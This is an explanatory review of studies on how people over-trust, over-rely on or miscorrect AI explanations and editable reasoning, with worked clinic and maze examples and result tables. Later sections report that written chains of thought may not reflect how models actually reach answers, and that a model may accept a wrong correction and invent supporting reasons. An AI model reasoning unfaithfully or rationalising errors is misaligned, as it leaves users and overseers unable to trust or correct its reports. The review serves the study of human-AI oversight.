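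The accuracy figure can lead to similar circular reasoning. Suppose the user tries 125, 130 and 135, sees accuracy peak at 130 and locks that value as medical knowledge. The user has taken a pattern from the training data, possibly a chance one, and put it back into the model as if it came from an independent source. Better data could have corrected the cut-off, but the lock prevents that.

Being able to change an algorithm may also make people more willing to use it. People tend to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, a tendency called algorithm aversion. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people can overcome this aversion if they can modify the algorithm's advice. This helps when people would otherwise ignore a good algorithm, but it would do harm when the user has just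 made the model worse.

Later evidence on this point is mixed. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) in which letting users correct a model lowered their trust in it and their estimate of its accuracy. The kind of correction may explain the difference. Adjusting a piece of advice leaves people with an answer they like, whereas they are repeatedly reminded of a model's errors when they have to correct one after another. Editing a tree can involve both, and the CoExplain study did not test whether people would keep using the models they had edited.

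### What people who overestimate themselves do with advice

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju asked 249 people to answer four-option logic questions, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer. The questions came in batches of six, and the AI was right on four in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were correct. The researchers subtracted the actual number from this estimate, so a positive result meant that the participant had overestimated their performance.

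The following percentages are averages for the first batch. The last two columns cover only questions on which the AI's answer differed from the participant's first answer and one of the two was right.

| Self-assessment | Final answers correct | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 45% | 73% | 73% |
| Accurate | 61% | 42% | 59% |
| Too low | 72% | 35% | 33% |

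People who overestimated themselves switched to the AI's answer in 32% of all disagreements, compared with 53% for those who judged themselves accurately. They turned down most of the correct advice, but they also gave up most of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The figures for wrong advice are rough, because each person saw only two wrong answers from the AI in a batch, and the gap between the top two groups in that column was not significant. Still, they don't suggest that overconfidence protects people from over-reliance. Someone who knows little about blood pressure could reject a good suggestion and accept a bad one because they can't tell them apart.

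Some of these differences come from how people were grouped. Someone who expects four correct answers but gets two is classed as overestimating. If that person had accepted two more pieces of correct advice, they would have scored four and been classed as accurate. Rejecting correct advice can therefore put people in the top row even if they didn't reject it because of an inflated view of themselves. Measuring self-assessment on a separate set of questions would avoid this problem.

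He, Kuiper and Gadiraju also tested a tutorial. Between the two batches, about half of the participants worked through four questions with feedback. When they answered incorrectly, they saw the correct answer and an explanation of why it was right and theirs was wrong. The AI was wrong on two of the four questions, so participants saw its mistakes as well as their own. Among the 87 participants who had misjudged themselves in the first batch, the average gap between estimated and actual scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

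Their use of advice changed in opposite directions. Each cell gives the percentage before the tutorial and then after it.

| | Had overestimated themselves (50 people) | Had underestimated themselves (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 46, then 51 | 73, then 55 |
| Correct advice rejected | 76, then 64 | 32, then 55 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 71, then 48 | 28, then 70 |

The declines in the right-hand column met the researchers' threshold for significance, but the improvements in the left-hand column did not. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that the tutorial taught underestimators how well they were doing and gave them an illusion of superiority over the AI. Such an illusion could explain why they rejected more correct advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that they also accepted more wrong advice.

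Luck may account for much of the pattern. Even without a tutorial, people who score higher than they expected on six questions have often been lucky and tend to do worse on the next six, while those who score lower than expected tend to improve. Comparing these groups with similar people who had no tutorial would separate the effect of luck from that of the tutorial. Across all participants, those who took the tutorial did no better on the second batch than those who didn't.

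These results come from advice on single questions. A tutorial for editors would have the harder task of teaching users how often their rules are right across many patients, which a few worked examples can't show.

### When the user is right and the data are wrong

A user who sets the data aside and locks a rule may also be an expert correcting a real fault. Pesenti and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses disease from X-rays using background details that happen to correlate with the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which leaves a mark in the corner of the image. A model that learned to rely on the mark would score well on other images from that hospital, because the mark appears on those too, but do badly anywhere else.

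A radiologist who tells the system to ignore the corner is right to do so, even though the accuracy figure falls. On the screen, this correction looks the same as the clinic user's insistence on 130. But the radiologist can explain why the data are misleading and check the explanation on images from another hospital, while the clinic user has only the five remembered patients. Pesenti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experts removed faults of this kind from models used in scientific research and ordinary users quickly adapted spam filters to their own needs.

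Their own experiments tested whether people correct explanations well, and whether the order in which they see the AI's mistakes distorts their corrections. The order matters because an early impression of the AI could become fixed. Nourani and colleagues (2021) had found that people who saw a system succeed early over-relied on it, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it.

Pesenti and colleagues recruited 713 people for two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an AI had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The AI was fictitious, which let the researchers control when it made mistakes. In the first experiment, its accuracy over 40 images rose from 40% to 80%, fell from 80% to 40% or stayed at 60%. In the second, participants completed one session at 40%, 60% or 80% accuracy, were told that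 the AI had been updated, and then completed the same session at 60%.

The boxes that participants confirmed or moved covered about 76% of the correct area in the first experiment and 78% in the second session of the second experiment. Coverage fell to 69% in both when the AI had put the box in the wrong place. The order in which participants saw the AI's mistakes made little difference. The clearest effect was in the first experiment, on difficult images with a misplaced box. Participants who had seen most of the mistakes early left their box overlapping the AI's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. The groups' ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ in either experiment.

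This is good evidence that people can correct an AI's explanations without early impressions biasing them much. It is weaker evidence against overconfidence, because nearly everyone is an expert at finding faces, and Pesenti and colleagues did not ask participants how sure they were of each correction. A misplaced box is also easier to spot than a wrong blood-pressure cut-off, since 130 looks as reasonable on the screen as 150.

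## Over-reliance: how AI suggestions are accepted unchecked

A user with no firm view about blood pressure is more likely to defer to the AI than to lock a cut-off. Suppose this user types 130 as a guess and asks CoExplain to improve the tree. CoExplain shows a complete alternative beside the user's tree, with a cut-off of 138 and a new cholesterol test for patients aged 50 or under. The accuracy shown below the trees is 70% for the user's and 74% for the AI's, and the user accepts the new tree.

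To check the suggestion, the user would have to work out which patients would get a different rating and how many of them had heart disease. The screen lists the changes but gives only one accuracy figure for the whole tree. If the new cut-off adds 30 correct ratings per 1,000 training cases and the cholesterol test adds 10, the user sees only a combined gain of 4 percentage points. The cholesterol test might fit a chance pattern in those cases and make ratings worse for the clinic's own patients. Adding the changes one at a time wouldn't reveal this, and it would still take more effort than accepting the whole tree with a click. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort against how bad a mistake would be.

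The accepted tree becomes the starting point for the next round. CoExplain's similarity sliders compare each new suggestion with the current tree, so a high setting that once protected the user's 130 now protects the AI's 138 and its cholesterol test. Changes can also build up. If the AI makes three edits in each of four rounds, the user sees three differences each time, but the last tree may differ from the first by twelve edits. CoExplain users averaged only 1.59 rounds, so most had little chance to accumulate that many changes.

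### Why participants gave way

CoExplain users accepted 89.74% of the AI's edits, and some explained why to Chen and colleagues. C15 decided to follow the AI on house prices because it "kept rejecting" the age of the house. But repeated rejections add little evidence when the AI is working from the same data. The AI's pre-training data also included only houses from one side of the 50-year divide between newer and older ones. If its edits were based on that data too, age could look less useful than it is across the whole market.

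C24 let the AI restructure the tree because "It's very complex, and my own one is very simple." Complexity is a poor sign of quality, since a tree with more tests can fit the training data more closely, including accidental patterns. It also makes a tree harder to check. C19, who knew about real estate, also judged the AI's approach by its complexity but reached the opposite verdict, complaining that its approach to house prices was "way too simple".

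C21, a pharmacy student, accepted a new cut-off for maximum heart rate because "I'm not familiar with the numbers". But C25 thought a large change to a cholesterol cut-off was wrong, and C17 complained that the AI had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from the house-price tree. We can see from these remarks how people decided, but we can't judge whether their decisions were good.

### When it pays to accept everything

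C21's reason may have been a good one. Suppose that a share r of the AI's suggestions are right. A user who accepts them all is right with a share r of them. A user who checks them rejects a share w of the wrong suggestions, which is a gain, and a share g of the right ones, which is a loss. Checking improves the result only if

w / g > r / (1 − r)

If 80% of suggestions are right, the user must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one to do better than accepting everything. If half are right, any ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones is enough. Someone who knows nothing about heart rates would reject both kinds equally often, so they would do better to accept everything whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

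The formula treats the two errors as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong suggestion does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the ratio needed at 80% falls from four to two. The formula also requires the user to know roughly how often the AI is right about the patients in question, but the figure below the tree covers only the training data.

### Text explanations and expertise: the tutoring study

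In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by crediting effort instead of saying "good job". The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from the recruitment site Prolific, and all first completed a short lesson on effective praise. They judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with it. The AI gave its verdict alone, or its verdict with written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. It was wrong about 4 of every 20 responses.

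The figures below are percentages. The first row shows how often people working alone made mistakes on the responses that the AI got wrong and on those it got right.

| | Wrong advice accepted: tutors | Wrong advice accepted: others | Right advice rejected: tutors | Right advice rejected: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6 | 53.6 | 25.1 | 22.3 |
| Verdict only | 66.0 | 75.5 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
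| Text reasoning | 75.0 | 79.7 | 15.6 | 11.5 |
| Highlighting | 65.4 | 79.2 | 20.2 | 9.9 |
| Both | 71.8 | 83.9 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Without AI advice, people still erred on about half of the cases the AI got wrong, so these were hard cases. Seeing the AI's verdict raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for the other participants. Participants did not record an answer before they saw the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, criticise this way of measuring over-reliance because it counts people who would have been wrong without the advice.

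Text reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. It raised the tutors' acceptance of wrong advice from 65.7% to 73.4% and cut their rejection of right advice from 20.4% to 15.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without highlighting. The other participants changed in the same directions but by less. Both effects were significant across all participants. Highlighting had no reliable effect on either error, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy.

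Participants seem to have read the reasoning, since they spent 10 to 12 seconds on each response that included it and 6 to 7 seconds when they saw only the verdict, but they evidently didn't check it. Casolin and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with 274 people. Explanations that included examples appeared to make the AI's predictions easier to understand, but they were also associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

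Tutors rejected more of the AI's correct advice than the other participants did, while the others accepted more of its wrong advice. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, accepting its advice more readily helped the others, who averaged 74.7% correct against the tutors' 71.2%. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical or confident in their expertise. But the tutors' experience gave them no measurable advantage on this task, since without the AI they averaged 69.6% and the others 71.4%. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, so expertise may not explain the difference.

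In every condition with AI, both groups were only about 1.6 to 2.1 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, that ratio had to be above four for rejecting advice to raise their scores. Over-reliance was common, but they would all still have scored higher by accepting every piece of advice.

In this task, people accepted or rejected one verdict at a time. The effect of text reasoning would carry over to editing if users judged a suggested rule by how convincing the argument for it sounded. CoExplain shows a tree and an accuracy figure instead of an argument, but Chen and colleagues have tried a version in which a language model suggests edits, and such a model could easily add an argument for each edit.

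### Right answers with wrong explanations

A user may also learn something false from a suggestion that makes the model more accurate. C21 at first could not see why the AI gave age so little priority, then concluded that "age isn't a strong factor, so it makes sense." But a tree may leave out age because another attribute carries much of the same information, so it can predict well even if age matters.

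Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested what people learn from wrong explanations. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six photographs alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. One group had no AI. The other three saw the AI's classification, which was always right, with no explanation, a correct explanation or an incorrect one. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the photograph but described them in terms of the wrong style.

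At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions for correctness, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. All figures are percentages.

| | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| Classification only | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Correct explanation | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
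| Incorrect explanation | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

Incorrect explanations lowered participants' accuracy during the task compared with correct ones. Some people who read incorrect explanations must have rejected a right answer, which is under-reliance. Participants could check the explanations against a correct description of the three styles, which they could open at any time.

The evidence on what participants learned is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Spitzer and colleagues predicted that people given incorrect explanations would do worse once they were on their own. But the 9-point gap between them and people given correct explanations was not statistically significant, and they did about as well as people given no explanations. All three groups with AI also did better than they had on their first six photographs.

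The clearest sign of harm is in the descriptions, where people who had read incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than people who had seen only the classifications. The differences between their scores and those of the other two groups could be due to chance. This suggests that an incorrect explanation can leave people with a poorer understanding of a subject than no explanation, though the evidence is one comparison between groups of 40.

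Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) also paired accurate advice with misleading explanations, using logic puzzles. They report that the explanations influenced participants' decisions, and call this the "XAI halo effect".

In both experiments, people received advice and could not change the system. The lasting effect that Spitzer and colleagues found matters for editing if users base the rules they write later on what the AI's suggestions have taught them. An editor with a false idea about age, for example, could build it into the next tree.

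### Giving up "I don't know"

Users can avoid making a model worse by leaving alone the parts they don't understand. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people rarely admit ignorance once an AI's answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

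In the first experiment, participants without AI withheld 36% of all their answers, compared with 6% for those who could ask it. In the second, which used pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for withholding. In the fourth experiment, with 843 people, a reminder of this rule appeared with every question.

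| | Withheld | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| AI on request, no money at stake | 2 | 11 | 87 |
| No AI, money at stake | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| AI on request, money at stake | 8 | 16 | 76 |

People who could use the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it.

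Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. When money was at stake, people without AI were right in 46% of the answers they gave, while those with AI were right in 17%. On average, those without AI lost about 3 cents over six questions and those with AI lost about 36 cents. Money made people more careful, and they asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. But it raised the share of withheld answers by similar amounts with and without AI, so most of the gap between the groups remained.

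The AI also made people more confident. In an earlier experiment in the series, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it, although the AI group was right only 10% of the time. Over-reliance produced this overconfidence, which could make users less willing to reconsider a change they have accepted.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. Someone used to AI systems that are usually right could reasonably expect the same here, and by the formula above would be right to accept nearly everything. The experiments measure how much harm that habit does when the AI is unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested whether people would withhold as rarely when the AI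 is usually right.

Advice affected participants even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people withheld 1% of their answers when no money was at stake and 7% when it was, compared with 35% and 39% without the AI. CoExplain makes suggestions only on request, but an editing tool that displayed them continuously would resemble this experiment more closely.

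Unlike these participants, editors have some evidence to check, because the accuracy figure may reveal a bad suggestion. The result applies to editors only if that figure fails to reveal the mistake and they have a real option to leave the question undecided. CoExplain limits that option because every test needs a cut-off, though a user who doesn't know the right heart rate can leave the test out or keep the existing value. C21 didn't know where to set a cut-off, as E7 and E11 didn't when they edited by hand, but C21 could accept the AI's number.

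### Mistakes that survive editing

To test over-reliance in editing directly, researchers could plant known mistakes in an AI's explanation, let people edit it and count the mistakes that remain. The editors would also need to see correct passages that look doubtful, so that anyone who changed everything would not get a perfect score. Doctors do similar editing when they correct AI-written notes, although those notes describe single patients and do not control a model.

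People often catch many errors when they review drafts. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected details that could change a note's meaning, such as names and doses.

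*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them before sending. This suggests that people don't always accept finished text from an AI. But the amount of editing doesn't show how well they checked it. Clinicians also reorganised and shortened their AI-drafted notes, and someone can rewrite a paragraph for style and leave a wrong dose in it.

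Doctors can check the note against their memory of the conversation, but the clinic user has no such memory to help them check a cut-off of 138. Users would need comparable knowledge of the rule, or of the patients it covers, for editing to catch errors in a tree as well as it does in a note.

*For the record* warns that even doctors may struggle to spot omissions, because they have to notice what is absent. CoExplain makes one kind of omission easier to see by listing every test the AI removed from the user's tree, and C17 did notice the missing bathrooms and bedrooms. But if neither the user nor the AI ever included a test for smoking, the list would not show that it was missing.

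## What visible reasoning corrects and what it leaves uncorrected

Displaying an AI's reasoning, like listing its changes, can help only with mistakes that appear in what is shown. Chen and colleagues expect an editable explanation to reduce both overconfidence and over-reliance because the user and the AI work on the same visible rules. This works for a mistake in the model only if four conditions hold.

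| Condition | What happens at the clinic without it |
|---|---|
| The explanation has fidelity | The network also relies on which ward referred the patient, but the tree shows only age and blood pressure. The user edits the tree, and the ward keeps affecting the ratings. |
| The user is able to check it | The user sees a cut-off of 138 but has no records or medical knowledge that could show whether it is right. |
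| The user does check it | The user has last year's records and could test the cut-off on them, but accepts it with a click. |
| The edit takes effect | The user finds that 138 is wrong and changes it to 150 on the screen, but the network keeps using 138. |

A mistake is corrected only if the explanation shows it, the user knows enough to recognise it, the user looks closely enough to find it, and the edit takes effect, so the losses at each step compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 mistakes. The explanation shows 80 of them, users know enough to recognise 56 of those, they look closely enough to find 28, and 21 of their edits take effect. If the other rates stayed the same, a perfectly faithful explanation would raise the number of corrected mistakes only from 21 to about 26, while getting users to find every mistake they could recognise would double it to 42.

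Users can also introduce mistakes themselves. If a user types the wrong cut-off, say 130, into CoExplain, it is on the screen and in the network from the start, so fidelity and effect are not the problem. Someone has to check the cut-off to catch the mistake, but a user who is already sure of 130 has little reason to check it.

### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* tests when people bother to check an AI's answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

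In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no reliable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how much effort the path saves. Finding the exit of a small maze is about as easy as following the highlighted path, but in a large maze, checking whether the path crosses a wall is much quicker than searching for the exit.

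The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI gave its path as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group was small and each person saw only about three wrong suggestions, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI once they can see that it is wrong.

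Higher rewards also made a difference. In large mazes, 114 people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last study, 76 people could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

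We can express this as a simple comparison. Checking a suggestion is worthwhile if its effort is less than

chance that the suggestion is wrong × chance that a check reveals it × cost of the mistake

Suppose a user thinks that one suggestion in five is wrong, that a check would reveal half of the wrong ones, and that each missed mistake adds an hour of work later. By that estimate, a check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes. If comparing two cut-offs takes 15 minutes of searching through records, the user will reasonably skip it. Checking would be worthwhile if a display cut the search to 4 minutes, or if each missed mistake added three hours of work.

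Users who cannot recognise a bad cut-off have no chance of finding one by checking. No display or bonus makes checking worthwhile for them, so motivating them does not help until they can recognise one. Whether a user finds checking worthwhile also depends on who a mistake would harm. An edit to the clinic's tree can change 300 ratings, but most of the harm falls on the patients, not on the user deciding whether to spend 15 minutes checking.

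Mazes suit visible reasoning because the picture contains everything needed to check a path. Vasconcelos and colleagues used only accurate explanations, which always showed the route to the suggested exit, including any wall it crossed, so they did not test explanations that misrepresent the AI. A wrong blood-pressure cut-off has no visible error like a crossed wall, and the evidence that could show whether a cut-off is right is in the patients' records.

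Written directions did not increase over-reliance in the mazes, but written reasoning did in Chen, Li and colleagues' study of tutors. This may be because the tutors read reasons for the AI's verdict, whereas a list of turns gives people no reason to believe that the exit is right.

### Finding a faulty step in written reasoning

Language models usually explain their answers in prose. In chain-of-thought, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the clinic example, it might write, "The patient is 55. A reading of 140 is below 150. The risk is therefore low." Real chains are often much longer, and a reader has to keep track of each quantity from one sentence to the next.

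*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary text with three interactive formats. iCoT shows one step at a time beside a summary of the problem, with matching colours for each quantity. iPoT presents the same steps as lines of simplified code, and iGraph presents them as a diagram of connected boxes.

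In the study, 125 undergraduates each used one format to review ten solutions to school maths problems. Nine of the ten contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step or a wrong operation. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step.

| | Judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
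| iCoT | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| iPoT | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| iGraph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The figures in the first column, which Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues call error-detection rates, are hard to interpret. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. A format could therefore raise the score by making people more suspicious.

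The second column is better evidence, because a reader who suspects a mistake still has to find it. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text on both measures.

The time differences are less certain, since no two formats differed significantly on time. The paper also prints the same overall test result for judgements, faulty steps and time, presumably a copying error. The comparisons between pairs of formats have their own test results, which do not depend on the overall one.

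These participants had all taken a maths course beyond high school, so they almost certainly knew enough to check school problems. This suggests they missed many of the mistakes in ordinary text because it took effort to follow. But the study cannot show which change helped, because each interactive format added a summary, colours and a new layout at once.

When 90% of solutions are wrong, readers also have an unusually good reason to check them. By the comparison above, checking is then worth nine times as much as when 10% are wrong. People who use a mostly accurate AI may find a far smaller share of its mistakes, even in the clearest format.

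### Rewriting the steps

Participants in that study could move through the reasoning but could not change it. *Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) proposes a way for users to edit a model's chain of thought through conversation. The model numbers its steps and asks whether the user wants to change any. If the user replaces a step, the model revises the later steps that depend on it, shows the new version and asks again. It gives a final answer only after the user confirms the reasoning.

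At the clinic, the user could replace "A reading of 140 is below 150" with "A reading of 140 is above 130, which is high". The model should then change its conclusion from low risk to high. Unlike an edit to the tree, this edit changes the answer only for that patient, and the model reasons from scratch about the next one unless the system stores the correction.

Editing can also add to the work of checking. In Yoo's worked example, the user asks how language models can treat minority dialects fairly, then revises one step to recognise that differences between dialects do not all come from a lack of training data. The model rewrites the five steps after it. To check the result, the user would have to read all five again.

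Co-CoT is a prompt that instructs a language model to change only the steps that depend on an edit and to base its answer strictly on the latest version. The model may fail to follow either instruction, and Yoo reports no test of how often it succeeds or whether users reason better with Co-CoT.

Yoo also suggests recording users' edits so that the model can adopt their habits in later reasoning. This would save users from repeating good corrections. But if a user wrongly believed that 130 was the right cut-off, the model could begin to use that cut-off unprompted, and the user might take this as independent support for it.

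### Felt control and measured accuracy

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an editing system called Hippo with users. Hippo arranges the reasoning of the language model DeepSeek-R1 by topic in a branching diagram. Users can add, rewrite or delete boxes, and Hippo pauses at some boxes to prompt users for information, such as the budget for a trip. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

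Sixteen people used both Hippo and a simpler version that showed the reasoning as ordinary text, which they could also edit. They considered two dilemmas: whether to step in when ageing parents mismanage their money, and whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality. Afterwards, they rated each version from 1 to 7.

| | Editable text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | .003 |
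| Making sense of its topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | .004 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | .012 |
| Confidence in one's decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | .049 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | .147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | .267 |

Both versions let people edit, so participants probably felt more in control with Hippo because of its layout and its requests for information. One participant said of the plain version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Even in Hippo, people rarely changed the reasoning unless the system prompted them for input.

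None of these ratings measures accuracy. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so Pang and colleagues could not tell whether people's higher confidence was justified. The increase in confidence could also easily be chance, since it barely reached the usual significance threshold of .05 and the study had nine ratings.

With Hippo, ratings of caution about the final answer rose for seven people and fell for seven. One person who became less cautious had spent more time on the reasoning and explained, "I trust the final response to align with my feedback." This trust is reasonable if the model follows the feedback and the feedback is right, but the participant had no way to check either.

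### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Researchers can measure a decision tree's fidelity by counting how often it agrees with the network. A chain of thought does not make predictions for other patients, so its fidelity needs different tests. Researchers can add something to the question that sways the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. They can also change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

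Suppose a model rates a patient's risk as high because the notes include a referral from a heart specialist, but its visible reasoning covers only blood pressure. A user notices a mistake in the blood-pressure step and corrects it. The rating stays high, and even a careful reader couldn't tell why from the reasoning, because it leaves out the referral.

An answer can change after an edit by chance, because language models choose their words partly at random. If the answer changes in 10 of 100 repeats without an edit and in 12 of 100 with one, the edit has had almost no effect. An edit that reliably changes the answer shows only that the edited step matters, and the reasoning may still leave out something that matters more.

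There is good reason to doubt that chains of thought are complete. Pang and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) as evidence that, on maths and coding problems, written reasoning may not represent how a model reached its answer. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed models giving correct answers after incorrect steps, and repeating an old answer after the numbers in the question had changed. They don't report how often either happened.

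A language model generates each word from the text before it, including its own written reasoning, so changing a step can change the answer. But the model also has the original question and what it learned in training, and either can lead it back to the old answer.

Hippo's display is another step removed from the model because a second model, GPT-4o, arranges DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into the diagram and decides which boxes match each sentence of the final answer. Users can point to a sentence and see the matching boxes light up. Pang and colleagues warn that a match in meaning does not show that the box caused the sentence. A user who sees an edited box light up could easily think that the box caused the sentence.

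### How often an edit takes effect

*Deep Interaction* addresses a familiar problem in which a language model agrees that it made a mistake after a user points it out, then repeats it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by letting users edit the model's reasoning directly instead of describing the mistake in conversation.

Their system reworks the edited text before the model sees it. It compares the edited text with the original and bolds the user's changes. It also removes filler and hides numbers in the steps before the edit, and deletes most of what comes after it. Another language model condenses the result into a short guide, which the first model receives with the original question. In a test that left out the preparation of the text, the success of corrections fell by 23%. A user's edit alone may therefore have much less effect than the user expects.

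The table gives the correction rate, the percentage of attempts in which the model followed a correction and got the targeted step right.

| | Correction by conversation | Direct edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 79 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 | 71 | 83 |

Direct edits worked better with all three models, but still failed in 10% to 21% of attempts. On a separate set of 20,000 difficult maths and science questions, the correction rate for direct edits ranged from 63% in biology to 72% in maths. The three models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may follow edits more reliably.

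Most of these corrections came from an automated stand-in for the user, which worked from reference solutions. The failures therefore mostly show models not following good corrections, and are weak evidence about whether people can produce them. In a smaller test, university students tried to correct 200 of the hardest problems. They succeeded on 10 within one round of correction, 58 within two, 112 within three and 172 within four. Someone who stopped after one sensible edit would have left nearly all of these problems unsolved.

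Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether corrected reasoning helps with later questions. Given the same question again with the corrected reasoning, the model was right 92% of the time, compared with 61% when given the earlier conversation instead. When the question had different numbers, the figures were 59% and 27%. The correction carried over only partly to new cases, whereas a new cut-off in the clinic's tree applies to every patient over 50.

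Making a model follow users' edits more often helps only if the edits correct more steps than they spoil. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user makes 100 edits, of which 70 would correct a wrong step and 30 would spoil a right one. If the model follows 80% of both kinds, it corrects 56 steps and spoils 24, a net gain of 32. If it follows 90%, the net gain is 36. But if only 40 of the edits would correct a step and the other 60 would spoil one, following 80% gives a net loss of 16, and following 90% gives a net loss of 18.

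Zhou, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong correction and then produce reasons to support it. They don't report how often this happens. The supporting reasons would be especially misleading to an overconfident user because they would look like the AI's own judgment.

### Edits to rules and edits to plans

In CoExplain, the edited tree becomes the network that makes the predictions, so the model has no separate knowledge that could lead it back to the old rule. This largely ensures that an edit takes effect, but users still have the harder job of checking whether the edit is right. The approach also works only where a small set of rules can do the task. A tree with four or five attributes can rate a patient's risk, but it can't answer an open question about dialects or advise someone about a friend. For such tasks, users have to edit text that a language model may not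 follow.

A plan falls somewhere between a rule and a chain of thought. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software. The agents helped with six simulated everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking flights and making credit-card payments. An agent wrote a plan in steps, then carried it out one step at a time, and users could take part at both stages.

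Because the agent turns each step of the plan into an action, editing a step should change what the agent does. If the plan lists the wrong date for a flight and the user corrects it, the agent should book the flight for the new date, and the user can check the booking afterwards. A plan has fidelity if the agent does what the plan describes, which is much easier to observe than whether a paragraph of reasoning produced an answer.

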